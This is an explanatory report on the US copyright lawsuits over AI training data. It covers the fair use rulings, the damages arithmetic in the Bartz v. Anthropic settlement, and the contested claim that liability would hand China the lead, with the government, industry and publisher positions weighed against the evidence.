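# Could lawsuits over training data slow American AI relative to China? The arguments and the evidence on legal chilling effects in technology

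## The lawsuits over training data and how damages are calculated

Authors, news publishers, record labels, film studios and other rights holders have sued AI developers, mostly in US federal courts, accusing them of copying works without permission to train AI models. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, filed the first of these suits in 2020, and dozens more followed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The developers' main defence is fair use, the US rule that permits some copying without permission. Courts decide whether it applies case by case, using four factors.

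The lawsuits are now part of the debate over competition with China. Developers and the US government say that large, uncertain liability would cut investment in American AI and help China. Their opponents reply that courts move too slowly and award too little to matter, or that paying for data would cost little. The two sides disagree about litigation risk (the chance and size of losses from lawsuits, including damages, legal costs, delay and court orders to stop). They also disagree about whether that risk has a chilling effect, meaning that fear of legal consequences reduces lawful or useful activity, beyond what the law forbids. Testing these claims requires looking first at what judges have held so far and at the unusual way American law calculates damages for infringement.

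The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World keeps a running count of the suits in *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos*, a chart it updates every few weeks. It listed 97 US suits on 27 March 2026, 113 on 23 May, 128 on 19 July and 139 on 31 August, or about eight new suits a month. The pace seems to have held since. Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, counted eight new AI copyright suits that month for the Copyright Alliance, a rights holders' group, though the group and the blog count separately and their figures cannot be combined. The blog's total also somewhat overstates the number of training disputes. It includes shareholder suits at Adobe and Microsoft, record labels' action against a pirate site and Google's suit against a scraping company, along with cases that the parties have since settled or dropped.

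Besides copyright infringement, plaintiffs have sued for breach of contract (usually a website's terms of use), invasion of privacy, misuse of a person's voice or likeness, and circumvention of the technical barriers that control access to a site. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Creative & media*, a class action by musicians against the music generator Suno rests entirely on publicity and biometric privacy law.

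### Copying, infringement and fair use

A large language model is a program that predicts the next fragment of a text. Developers train it by running enormous quantities of text through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, to reduce its errors. To do this, they download web pages and books, store them, remove duplicates and advertising, convert the words into numerical codes and pass the result through the model. Nearly every step leaves another copy on a disk or in memory. US copyright law gives authors the exclusive right to reproduce their work, and this right covers copies that no human reads. The finished model consists of weights and does not store the books as files, although users can sometimes extract passages that recurred often in the training data. One novel can therefore lead to four separate disputes: over how the developer obtained it, whether the developer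 was allowed to keep it, whether training on it was lawful, and whether the model's output repeats it.

A plaintiff must prove that it owns a valid copyright and that the developer copied original material from the work. The owner of an American work must also register it with the US Copyright Office before suing. Copying is seldom hard to prove in these cases, because developers' own records usually show what they downloaded. The main dispute is over fair use, which is a defence, so the developer must prove it.

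Judges weigh four factors in the Copyright Act. The first is the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it puts the work to a new purpose rather than supplying a substitute for it. The Supreme Court tightened that idea in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), holding that a new style or meaning may not be enough when the copy serves much the same purpose as the original. The second factor is the nature of the work, and a novel gets stronger protection than a summary of facts. The third is how much the defendant took. In training this is usually the whole work, though some judges care more about how much of it the public gets to see.

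Most of the disagreement in the training cases concerns the remaining factor, the effect of the use on the market for the work. A model might reproduce an author's text and so replace a sale. A rights holder may also count as a loss the fee that a developer avoids by copying without a licence (permission to use a work, usually for payment). Under a third theory, market dilution, models could produce so many competing novels, songs or articles that human ones sell less, even if no output resembles any particular work.

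### What the courts have held

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from shadow libraries, which are websites offering pirated books and papers, such as Library Genesis. It had also bought printed books in bulk, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (June 2025), Judge William Alsup of the federal trial court in San Francisco ruled that training on the books was fair use and highly transformative. He ruled that scanning the purchased books was also fair use, because Anthropic had only replaced paper copies it owned with digital ones. But keeping pirated copies in a permanent central library was not fair use, even if Anthropic later trained on some of them. Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) noted this split in its headline. The split has shaped bargaining since, because a developer could win on training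 and still owe large damages for how it obtained the books.

The three plaintiffs in *Bartz* had not alleged that Claude's output copied their books, so Alsup did not rule on outputs. A trial was to decide whether Anthropic had infringed wilfully and how much it owed in damages, but the parties settled first, so no appeals court reviewed Alsup's reasoning.

Two days after that ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court also found for a developer. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors had sued over Meta's Llama models, which the company had trained partly on books from shadow libraries. Chhabria agreed that the training was highly transformative, but he gave more weight to market harm and thought dilution was the most promising form of it. He wrote that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. Meta won because the authors had barely argued dilution and had offered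 no meaningful evidence of it. Chhabria rejected the arguments they did press. He found that Llama could reproduce only snippets of their books, and he regarded the claim of lost licence fees as circular, because a fee is owed only if the use is unfair, which the authors still had to show.

The judgment applies only to those thirteen authors, since Chhabria had not certified a class. He also let a separate claim proceed, that Meta had distributed pirated books to others while downloading them through a file-sharing network. He and Alsup flatly disagree about dilution. Alsup had compared the complaint to objecting that schools create rival authors by teaching children to write well. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*, both judges limited their rulings to the facts before them, and other authors with better evidence on sales could get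 a different answer from either judge.

The only appeals court to have ruled on AI training did so in a much odder case. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, wanted a search engine that would answer plain-language legal questions with passages from judicial opinions. It hired a contractor whose staff wrote about 25,000 memos, each pairing a question with four to six passages labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The drafters took many of the questions from Westlaw's headnotes, the short summaries of points of law that Thomson Reuters's editors write and place above each opinion. The passages they marked "great" were most often the ones Westlaw had linked to the headnote. ROSS trained its system on the memos, but its customers saw text from the opinions themselves, which are in the public domain.

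Judge Stephanos Bibas at first sent most of this to a jury, but later changed his mind. In *Thomson Reuters Enter. Ctr. GmbH v. Ross Intel. Inc* (Bibas, 2025), he granted Thomson Reuters summary judgment (a ruling without trial, on facts that no reasonable juror could dispute) on infringement and fair use. He had compared a batch of 2,830 headnotes with the memos and found 2,243 where the memo's question was so close to the headnote, and so unlike the underlying opinion, that copying was beyond argument. The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit affirmed on 29 September 2026. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), the court called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case". It found that the headnotes were creative enough to be protected, and that ROSS had used them for a highly similar purpose while aiming to compete directly with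 their owner. ROSS had run advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw, and some law firms had switched.

Commentators disagree about how far the Third Circuit's ruling reaches. ROSS's product was not generative AI and wrote nothing new. Before the judges heard argument, *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) listed further differences from the suits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, including the low creativity of legal summaries and the directness of the competition. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* noted that the court stressed this was not a generative AI case, but added that copyright lawyers expected its reasoning to be tested in pending AI suits almost at once. *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) argued the rights holders' view. *AI Training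 Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) went further and read the ruling as barring fair use wherever a market for licensing the data exists or is emerging. The court's own summary of its holding is narrower and depends on a would-be competitor using the material for much the same purpose.

Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objected that the court had mishandled merger, the doctrine that denies protection to words when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. Much of the case is unfinished. Jenner & Block's *Court Decides That Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training* noted that Bibas had left thousands more headnotes and other editorial content for trial.

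ROSS, which closed in 2021, asked the full Third Circuit to reconsider, complaining that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question" (Law360, *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*). The court refused on 2 December 2026, and ROSS's lawyers say they will petition the Supreme Court (Faisal, 2026, *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court*). The justices take only a small fraction of such petitions. Unless they take this one and reverse the ruling, it binds federal trial judges in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands, but not those in California or New York, where plaintiffs have filed most of the suits against large developers.

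The case to watch is *In re OpenAI* in New York, which combines more than a dozen suits against OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, including those of the Authors Guild and the New York Times, before Judge Sidney Stein. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that both sides asked Stein in September 2026 to decide fair use without a trial, and that he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders on 6 November. As of early December, he had not ruled.

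The briefs show that the argument since 2025 has turned to licensing markets. The Copyright Alliance (2026) told Stein that licensing markets for training data already exist, that their loss is a harm the law recognises, and that OpenAI's reliance on *Bartz* and *Kadrey* is misplaced. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), the law professor Matthew Sag disagreed on nearly every point. He argued that copyright owners cannot control markets for transformative uses, that nobody could license content at the scale of the internet, and that individual rights are a poor fit for a collective harm such as dilution. Both briefs cite *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*, a 1994 decision in which the appeals court above Stein counted lost licence fees as harm, at least in markets that were traditional, reasonable or likely to develop. Chhabria, in California, was free to call this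 theory of harm circular, but Stein has less room to do so. Much of the case may depend on whether he thinks a market for training data is "likely to develop", though a finding that training is strongly transformative could still outweigh any lost fees.

He could also split the question, as Alsup did. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and took neither side, proposed such a split in its brief, saying that training the models behind ChatGPT was likely fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers likely was not. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, described that filing and the US government's brief supporting fair use.

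No appeals court has yet decided whether training a generative model is fair use. Two trial judges have held that it is, one of them on grounds that invite another plaintiff to try again. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) concluded in early November that the law remained open, and the refusal to rehear *Ross* does not change that.

### How the damages add up

A copyright owner who wins can ask for actual losses plus the infringer's profits. These are nearly impossible to prove for training data, because nobody can say with confidence how much one novel among millions contributed to a model's revenue. Owners therefore choose statutory damages where they can, since these require no proof of actual loss. Under US copyright law, the judge or jury ordinarily sets an amount between $750 and $30,000 for each infringed work. The maximum rises to $150,000 for wilful infringement,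 and the minimum can fall to $200 if the infringer had no reason to know the copying was infringing. Damages depend on the number of works rather than the number of copies, so a developer who copies one book a thousand times owes one award.

The settlement in *Bartz* covered roughly 482,460 books, which makes the arithmetic easy to follow.

| Award per book | Where the figure comes from | Total for 482,460 books |
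|---|---|---|
| $750 | Ordinary minimum | $362 million |
| $3,000 | The settlement | $1.45 billion |
| $30,000 | Ordinary maximum | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000 | Maximum for wilful infringement | $72 billion |

Damages for the same books and the same conduct can thus be 200 times higher at the top of the table than at the bottom. Most of that range depends on wilfulness, which in practice means knowing that the copying was unlawful or recklessly ignoring the possibility that it was. A developer with a respectable fair use argument for training has a good defence against a charge of wilfulness, but that defence is weaker if its staff downloaded books from a site they knew hosted pirated copies.

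The number of eligible works matters just as much, and it can be far smaller than the number copied. Anthropic had downloaded over seven million files, and at the maximum for wilful infringement, damages for seven million books would exceed $1 trillion. But many files were duplicates, and an owner can generally claim statutory damages only for a work registered before the infringement began or within three months of publication. Exclusions like these cut the final list to about 7% of the original number. Many foreign, self-published and academic authors never register their work, so they cannot claim statutory damages.

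News publishers can claim more works. Rijo reports that those suing OpenAI assert 10.8 million and want damages for each article. That would be $8.1 billion at $750 apiece and $1.6 trillion at $150,000. An award could be much smaller, because the Copyright Act treats a compilation as a single work when damages are calculated. The count would fall sharply if a judge treated each newspaper issue as a compilation. A court could also find the total unconstitutional. In *Wakefield v. ViSalus* (2022), a case about unwanted telephone calls, the federal appeals court that covers California held that statutory damages lawful for each violation can become unconstitutional when they add up to a wildly disproportionate total. No one knows where that limit lies for copyright.

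Besides awarding damages, a judge can order an infringer to stop and order infringing copies destroyed. The law is unsettled on whether a trained model could count as such a copy. If a court ordered a model destroyed, the developer would lose the computing time used to train it as well as the sales.

### Why class certification matters

Taking a copyright case to trial costs far more than $3,000, or even $30,000, so few authors with a single book at stake would sue alone. But a class action lets a few plaintiffs represent everyone with the same claim, once a judge certifies the class. To do so, the judge must find, among other things, that the questions the members share outweigh those that differ among them. Statutory damages make that finding easier because no author has to prove a personal loss.

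A class action requires a way to identify its members. In July 2025 Judge Alsup certified a class of owners whose books Anthropic had taken from two shadow libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, whose catalogues identified each file. He refused to certify a class for Books3, an older pirated collection with poorer records. A developer's potential liability can therefore depend on how well a pirate site catalogued its files.

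Certification puts every claim against the company on one verdict. If 482,460 authors sued separately, some would win and some would lose, juries would choose different figures, and the total would settle near an average that lawyers could estimate and the company could plan for. A class trial has only one outcome, which may be far from that average. Suppose Anthropic had faced only a one-in-fifty chance of an award at the wilful maximum, and otherwise no risk of paying anything. Its expected loss would have been 2% of $72 billion, or about $1.45 billion, which is what the settlement works out to. The example is heavily simplified, since Alsup had already found the pirated library unlawful and some payment was nearly certain. But a company that the unlikely outcome would bankrupt may rationally pay more than its expected loss to avoid the trial. An appeal offers limited relief, because a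 defendant who loses normally has to post security for the judgment to hold off collection during the appeal.

When Anthropic asked the appeals court to review the class certification, it stressed that it faced potential liability in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It settled within weeks, before the trial scheduled for December 2025.

### The *Bartz* settlement and the authors who left it

Anthropic agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion in instalments, plus interest, or about $3,000 for each listed book before lawyers' fees. That per-book amount is four times the statutory minimum for ordinary infringement and 2% of the maximum for wilful infringement. Authors and publishers share the money where both hold rights. Anthropic also agreed to destroy the files it downloaded from the two libraries. Alsup gave preliminary approval in September 2025. The case later passed to Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín,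 and Mills dates final approval to July 2026.

In return, the class released its claims over Anthropic's past acquisition and use of the listed books, including their use in training. The release does not cover books missing from the list, anything Anthropic did after 25 August 2025, or claims that Claude's output copies a book. Nor does it license future training. Anthropic paid $3,000 per book to avoid a trial over piracy, after Judge Alsup had already ruled that the training itself was lawful. On his reasoning, a developer that had bought and scanned the same books would have owed their authors nothing beyond the cover price. The $3,000 is therefore not the price of training on a book, although both sides in later negotiations have reasons to treat it as a benchmark.

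Members of a class like this one may opt out, which means giving up their share of the settlement to sue on their own. John Carreyrou, the journalist who exposed the blood-testing company Theranos, did so. In December 2025 he and five other writers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Perplexity, objecting that class settlements let AI companies dispose of valuable claims cheaply. The maximum award for wilful infringement is $150,000 per registered book, fifty times what the settlement pays, and an author can seek a separate award from each company that copied the book. Opting out suits a writer with a well-known title and a lawyer willing to wait. A few dozen such plaintiffs are a much smaller financial risk to AI companies than a certified class, since a hundred books at $150,000 each come to $15 million.

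More suits against Anthropic have followed. The August chart from ChatGPT Is Eating the World lists cases by Chicken Soup for the Soul and the textbook publisher Cognella, but doesn't show which plaintiffs had opted out of *Bartz*. It also lists cases by music companies including Concord, BMG and Sony, whose songs the book settlement never covered. Mills reports that Canadian news publishers also sued Anthropic in October 2026. Their suit adds circumvention claims, which carry separate statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 per act.

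## The case that copyright liability would give China the lead

Well before Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, investors in AI warned that copyright claims could cost the United States its lead in the technology. The warning began with a venture capital firm, meaning one that invests in young private companies in exchange for part ownership. OpenAI and President Trump took it up, and on 1 September 2026 the Justice Department put a version of it to Judge Stein. They worded it quite differently, but the full argument needs five things to be true:

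1. Liability for training on copyrighted works could be very large.
2. Uncertainty about that liability discourages investment, or makes developers avoid useful data.
3. The disputed data matter to what the models can do.
4. Chinese developers do not carry the same burden.
5. The resulting gap in capability matters for national security.

### How the argument reached the White House

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz made the fullest version of this argument in an October 2023 comment to the US Copyright Office, which was studying AI. It wrote that making the developers of AI models bear actual or potential copyright liability would "kill or significantly hamper their development". It said investors had put billions of dollars into AI in the belief that copyright law permits copying a work to extract statistical patterns from it. If the law did not permit this, the firm expected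 investment to fall and American competitiveness and security to suffer. It also argued that licensing would not solve the problem, because a model needs so many works that anything more than a negligible fee for each would come to tens or hundreds of billions of dollars a year, which only the largest companies could pay.

The firm held stakes in AI start-ups, so it knew how investors thought but also had a financial interest in the outcome. Its prediction is hard to test. Investment in AI has soared since 2023, but no court has yet made the developer of a generative model pay for training as such, so the worst case the firm described has not happened. However, the firm also warned about *potential* liability, which developers have faced throughout that period.

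OpenAI made competition with China central to its case for fair use in March 2025, when it answered a White House request for ideas for an AI Action Plan. Two months earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had surprised American developers with a strong and cheap model. OpenAI wrote that, given the state's support for the industry, China's developers would surely have unfettered access to data, including copyrighted data. If American companies meanwhile lost fair use, it wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over". The company also criticised the European Union's text-and-data-mining exception, which allows copying works for computer analysis without a licence unless rights holders opt out, because the opt-outs leave developers unsure what they will be able to use.

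OpenAI was already defending itself against the New York Times when it wrote this. It gave no estimate of how much worse its models would be without the disputed works. It treated losing fair use as if it meant losing the data, although a developer without fair use could still buy licences or train on something else. OpenAI also asked the government to follow the copyright suits and weigh in where important principles were at stake, which the Justice Department did eighteen months later.

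In July 2025, at a Washington event for the release of the Action Plan, President Trump said that no country could have a successful AI programme if developers had to pay for every book and article. He called this "not doable" and said "China's not doing it", though the plan itself did not address copyright.

That October the Chamber of Progress, an advocacy group that large technology companies support, asked Trump for an executive order telling the Justice and Commerce Departments to oppose the certification of large classes and "heavily compounded" statutory damages, according to Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech Group Urges Trump to Intervene in AI Copyright Suits* (2025). This more technical request at least targeted the two rules that make potential damages so large. The American Prospect's *Progressive Tech Group Asks Trump to Block AI Copyright Cases* (2025), an unfriendly account of the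 request, also described the industry's legal exposure as "trillion-dollar". It objected that mass downloading of pirated works isn't fair use even if training is. So people on both sides accept that liability could be enormous, but they disagree about whether a court would ever award such a sum and whether the companies would deserve it.

The White House's legislative framework of March 2026 was milder. The administration took the view that training on copyrighted material "does not violate copyright laws". It encouraged Congress to consider licensing frameworks or collective rights systems, through which owners could bargain together, but advised it not to legislate on when a licence is required. The passages that the Justice Department later drew on contain no argument about damages, investment or China. The administration was willing at that point to let the courts settle fair use. Seven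 House Democrats have since reminded it of this in a letter, which Fischer (2026) described in *Scoop*, for the news site Axios.

### What the Justice Department told Judge Stein

A statement of interest sets out the federal government's view of a lawsuit to which it is not a party. The government needs no permission to file one but usually does so sparingly, and the judge is free to ignore it (Sag 2026, *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*). This filing broke with the Justice Department's years of favouring copyright owners, according to NOTUS's *‘Darn Unusual’ DOJ Filing Has the Trump Administration on Different Path*.

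The Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) discusses national security early, but for only about one page of nineteen, and does not contain the word "China". Most of the rest is ordinary copyright law. The Department argues that training is transformative, that outputs are a separate question, and that market dilution is not a harm that fair use recognises. Waldvogel (2026), in *DOJ urges judge to rule for OpenAI, Microsoft in N.Y. Times lawsuit*, reported the filing for the Washington Post as a claim about national security.

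In its passage on security, the Department cited a 2022 warning from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that failing to adopt and integrate AI could hinder national security. It added that foreign adversaries have similar goals. It concluded that legal rules that make it "significantly more difficult" to build an American AI industry threaten security and give an advantage to adversaries "who are not so encumbered".

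The auditors were writing about uses such as analysing intelligence and improving weapons. Their warning supports the claim that AI matters to the armed forces, which hardly anyone in this dispute denies. It has no bearing on whether paying for text would make AI significantly harder to build, or on whether adversaries are unencumbered. The conclusion depends on both being true, and the Department offered no evidence for either.

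The Department is more cautious in a footnote two pages later, where it "takes no position" on whether licensing would be financially or logistically feasible, given the number of works, the liability developers would face and the difficulty of coordinating so many owners. It also leaves open whether paid licensing would be an existential threat to the industry. It claims only that licensing would "at least hamper innovation" and put American companies at a disadvantage against competitors in countries that "do not consistently respect U.S. intellectual property law".

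The filing stops well short of the president's "not doable". Some retreat was perhaps to be expected, since lawyers must answer to the judge for what they sign, while a president speaking at a summit does not. But by staying silent on feasibility, the Department also gave up a useful legal argument. If no licensing market could work at the scale of the internet, lost fees would not count as harm under *Texaco*, and OpenAI's defence would be much stronger. Sag, who agrees with most of the filing, regretted that the Department had not better explained why licensing can work for millions of rights but not for billions. The White House had encouraged Congress to consider licensing systems only six months earlier, so government lawyers may not have wanted to call them impossible, though this is speculative.

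Vivek Shah, who runs Ziff Davis, one of the publishers suing OpenAI, found the Department's position muddled. According to Fischer and Flynn's (2026) summary in *Scoop*, he complained that the Department treats licensing as cumbersome but won't say whether it is feasible. Those two positions are compatible, because a burden can be real without being prohibitive. But the Department didn't indicate how large the burden is, so Stein has nothing to weigh.

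The Department said just as little about the size of liability. The filing does use the phrase "massive liability," but in a footnote about outputs, where the Department argued that a few anomalous reproductions of articles should not expose a developer to such liability for its outputs generally. The Department did not estimate damages for training or address the Chamber of Progress's points about class actions and statutory awards.

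It also addressed only the training stage, setting aside how developers acquire their data. That is a large omission if the worry is ruinous damages. Even if Stein accepted everything the Department wrote about training, a developer that had downloaded a shadow library would still face the kind of claim that Anthropic paid to settle.

### Whether fees would entrench the largest companies

The Department focused more on competition inside the United States. It argued that "only the largest technology companies might have the capital necessary" to pay for licences, which would leave them with an oligopoly. Much of the money would go to old media companies, because they have the biggest archives. Andreessen Horowitz had made much the same point about start-ups in 2023.

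This argument is plausible for start-ups. ROSS blamed Thomson Reuters's lawsuit when it shut down. But the argument is harder to apply to competition with China, because a few very well-funded companies build the leading American models. If they can afford licences, licensing would not stop the developers on whom the American lead now depends. OpenAI and Anthropic were start-ups not long ago, so fees that kept out their successors might slow American progress over many years. But that harm is slower and much less certain than losing the lead to China, and the Department didn't attempt to show it.

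The national interest could enter the legal test itself through *Google v. Oracle* (2021), in which the Supreme Court excused Google's copying of computer code for its Android phone software and said that courts judging market harm may also consider the public benefits of the copying. The Department relied on that passage to argue that the benefits of training far outweigh any harm to publishers, and added that language models can help security officials draw inferences from facts reported in the Times. But a judge who follows *Google* has to compare benefits with losses, and the relevant benefit is only what would disappear if OpenAI had to pay for its data. That may be far less than the whole value of AI to the country.

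The table sorts the statements by how they treat each premise. A premise is "argued" if the statement gives a reason for it, "asserted" if it is stated without a reason, and "assumed" if the conclusion needs it but it is left unstated.

| Premise | Andreessen Horowitz, 2023 | OpenAI, March 2025 | President Trump, July 2025 | Department of Justice, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability or fees could be very large | Argued, from the number of works | Not raised | Asserted | Assumed, with no estimate |
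| Uncertainty deters investment or use of data | Argued, from investors' expectations | Argued, from Europe's opt-outs | Not raised | Not raised |
| The disputed data matter to capability | Argued, from the quantity models need | Asserted | Assumed | Assumed |
| Chinese developers escape the burden | Assumed | Argued briefly, from state support | Asserted | Asserted of foreign rivals in general |
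| The gap matters for security | Asserted | Argued | Assumed | Argued |

Much of the argument depends on the disputed data being important, but its proponents offer little support for that premise. Andreessen Horowitz argued that models need enormous quantities of text, but this does not establish that they need the particular books and articles whose owners are suing. The government offered evidence that AI is important to security, which was the least contested of the five premises.

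### The reply from Congress and the publishers

Three House Democrats, Jamie Raskin, Jerrold Nadler and Hank Johnson, answered the Department with their own brief, one of many that Hendrix catalogued in November. In a press release carried by Targeted News Service on 31 October, they accused the Department of seeking "unlimited, free use" of Times journalism for AI companies and of encouraging the court to ignore federal statutes. They object to the security argument on the grounds that the government wants a blanket exemption Congress never authorised and names no specific threat.

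They are right that the Department named no threat. It did not identify a rival developer, a model that an American company had delayed or abandoned, or a military project that lacked data, and it attached no statement from a defence or intelligence official. A court that took the security claim seriously would want at least some of this evidence.

The complaint about Congress is only partly convincing. Fair use is in the Copyright Act, and Congress left judges to apply it case by case. If training is fair use, developers need no exemption, so whether they are asking for one depends on the question Stein has to decide. The word "unlimited" also goes too far, since the Department left outputs for separate treatment and did not defend piracy. "Blanket" is fairer, because although the Department acknowledged in its closing paragraph that fair use depends on specific facts, it had earlier urged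 Stein to reject "any argument that training LLMs on copyrighted texts violates copyright law".

The lawmakers' point about Congress is much stronger against national security as an independent reason to excuse copying, because Congress has already provided for copying that the government needs and kept compensation for the owner. Under section 1498 of the federal judicial code, when a contractor infringes a copyright on the government's behalf and with its consent, the owner can't sue the contractor but can claim compensation from the United States. The Department mentioned this law only to say that it did not apply, because the government had neither authorised OpenAI's conduct nor benefited from it in the sense that the law requires.

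Neither of the lawmakers' objections settles whether paying for data would slow American developers, or whether Chinese developers get the same data free. The threat could be real even if the government has described it badly. And if Congress has authorised no exemption, the country may still need one, but developers should then seek it from Congress, where Democrats will hold the majority from January.

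PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to give the Justice Department's fair-use statement* (2026) summarises the 21-page response that the Times, Ziff Davis and other news publishers filed on 28 September. The publishers argued that licence fees are small compared with what AI developers spend, and that licences already exist. Both points bear on whether the burden is large enough to matter. They also asked Stein to give the government's views "no weight at all", partly because the government filed before the parties had given him their evidence on fair use.

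They also objected that the Department had failed to engage with the Copyright Office's May 2025 report on AI training. That isn't quite right, because the Department dismissed the report's reasoning on market dilution as "threadbare" in a footnote. But it did pass over the report's discussion of copying from pirate sources, which is the more serious gap because the largest payment so far arose from such copying.

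Some of the criticism concerns how the Department reached its position. Fischer and Flynn reported that the filing surprised both the Copyright Office and the Patent and Trademark Office, and that no career antitrust lawyers had signed it. In the House letter, Representative Chellie Pingree and six colleagues asked the Department for its drafts and the names of any outside companies that had supplied analysis. These points weaken any suggestion that the filing reflects a government-wide assessment, though they don't make the argument about China false.

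### Losing the race and paying a cost

OpenAI's claim about the race, that copyright liability would give China the lead, is much stronger than the claim in the Department's footnote, that liability would hinder American developers somewhat. Suppose the best American models are six months ahead of the best Chinese ones, and lawsuits delay American developers by three weeks. Liability would then have hindered American developers without giving China the lead, so proving the weaker claim does little to establish the stronger one.

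Supporting the strong claim would require evidence of how large the American lead is and that copyright could erase it. That means estimating how much worse a model gets without the disputed works, or how much computing power a developer could no longer buy after paying a plausible award. It would also require evidence that Chinese developers can go on using the same works freely, including when they sell abroad. *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight* (Constantin, 2026) points to a provision that European lawmakers drafted with this problem in mind. Under Recital 106 of the EU's AI Act, providers who sell general-purpose models in Europe should respect its copyright rules wherever they trained. How far such rules, or China's own law, bind Chinese developers in practice is a separate question, but OpenAI's claim of "unfettered access" needs more support than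 a remark about state backing.

The weak claim needs much less evidence. It would be some evidence if a developer dropped a useful dataset on legal advice, or if a start-up lost funding because investors feared a suit. Better evidence would compare companies exposed to such claims with similar ones that were not, because AI investment can rise steeply and still be lower than it would have been without the legal risk. As the Department stated it, however, the weak claim is almost true by definition, because any fee is a cost and hampers innovation in the same sense that wages and electricity bills do. Justifying free use would require comparing that cost with what copyright gives in return, which includes paying people to write the books and articles that developers want.

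The case for ruinous liability is strongest for copying that has already happened. The Department's argument about licence fees concerns future copying, where a developer can either pay for the works or train without them. If it chooses sensibly, a licensing rule costs it no more than the cheaper option. A licensing bill of hundreds of billions of dollars, such as Andreessen Horowitz feared, would therefore do that much damage only if the works were worth that much to the developer. Damages for past copying have no such limit, because the developer can no longer avoid them by changing its data, and under American law they may bear no relation to what the data were worth.

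Legal uncertainty and the cost of data are separate harms that call for different remedies. If investors hold back because they cannot tell how the courts will rule, a clear ruling for either side would help. If the cost of paying for data slows developers, only a ruling in their favour or cheap licences would help. Andreessen Horowitz made both arguments, while the Justice Department argued only from cost.

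## The case that courts move too slowly to matter

The warning about China assumes that court rulings will affect American developers while they are still racing Chinese ones. Some lawyers doubt this because they expect developers to train, sell and replace several generations of models before any appeals court gives a final ruling. The judgment would then concern products that few people still use, and the companies would be rich enough to pay it. If these lawyers are right, the outcome of the fair use cases will make little difference to the race.

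Davies, who had represented Oracle in its long fight with Google, and Naydonov are partners at the law firm White & Case. Their paper, *Tracking The Slow Movement Of AI Copyright Cases* (2024), argued that technology funders were far too optimistic in expecting the Supreme Court to settle the AI copyright suits within a few years. The suits already involved seven federal trial courts and at least four courts of appeals, the losers would probably appeal, and an appeal takes about a year. The closest precedent the paper offered was the smartphone patent suits, most of which had ended by 2018, eleven years after the launch of the iPhone. On the same timescale, most of the AI suits would end by 2033, eleven years after the release of ChatGPT.

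Delay may also change who wins. In *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI*, Georgetown law professor Wilf-Townsend (2026) argued that fair use leaves judges room to decide either way, and that few will want to rule against an industry once much of the economy depends on it. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, the paper noted, planned to spend more on AI in 2026 than all but about two dozen countries produce in a year. Wilf-Townsend hopes the developers win, but thinks a legal system should not work this way.

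It is mostly lawyers who argue that courts move too slowly to matter. The funders in Davies and Naydonov's account expected a quick answer, and Andreessen Horowitz treated even potential liability as a present danger. But forecasters who expect AI to outperform human experts within a few years have good reason to accept the argument, because even a quick appeal would end too late on their timetable.

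Anthropic's revenue growth supports the point about ability to pay. Wilf-Townsend put the company's annualised revenue at $4 billion in the middle of 2025, $9 billion at the end of that year and nearly $20 billion by the following spring. The $1.5 billion settlement in *Bartz* was more than a third of the first figure but less than a twelfth of the last, so Anthropic could have afforded the same payment much more easily nine months later. But delay could also lead to higher statutory damages, since juries may consider a defendant's wealth when setting them.

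### How long the cases took

The table gives the dates of three famous copyright disputes over new technology and two over AI.

| Case | Filed | First appeals ruling on the merits | End of the case | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sony v. Universal (video recorders) | November 1976 | October 1981 | January 1984 | 7 years 2 months |
| Authors Guild v. Google (book scanning) | September 2005 | October 2015 | April 2016 | 10 years 7 months |
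| Oracle v. Google (computer code) | August 2010 | May 2014 | April 2021 | 10 years 8 months |
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross (legal search) | May 2020 | September 2026 | Unfinished | 6 years 7 months so far |
| New York Times v. OpenAI (language models) | December 2023 | None yet | Unfinished | 2 years 11 months so far |

OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020, GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, and GPT-6 was in use by September 2026. The gaps are roughly 33, 29 and 13 months. A case as long as the one over Google Books would last almost four generations at the slowest of those rates and nearly ten at the fastest.

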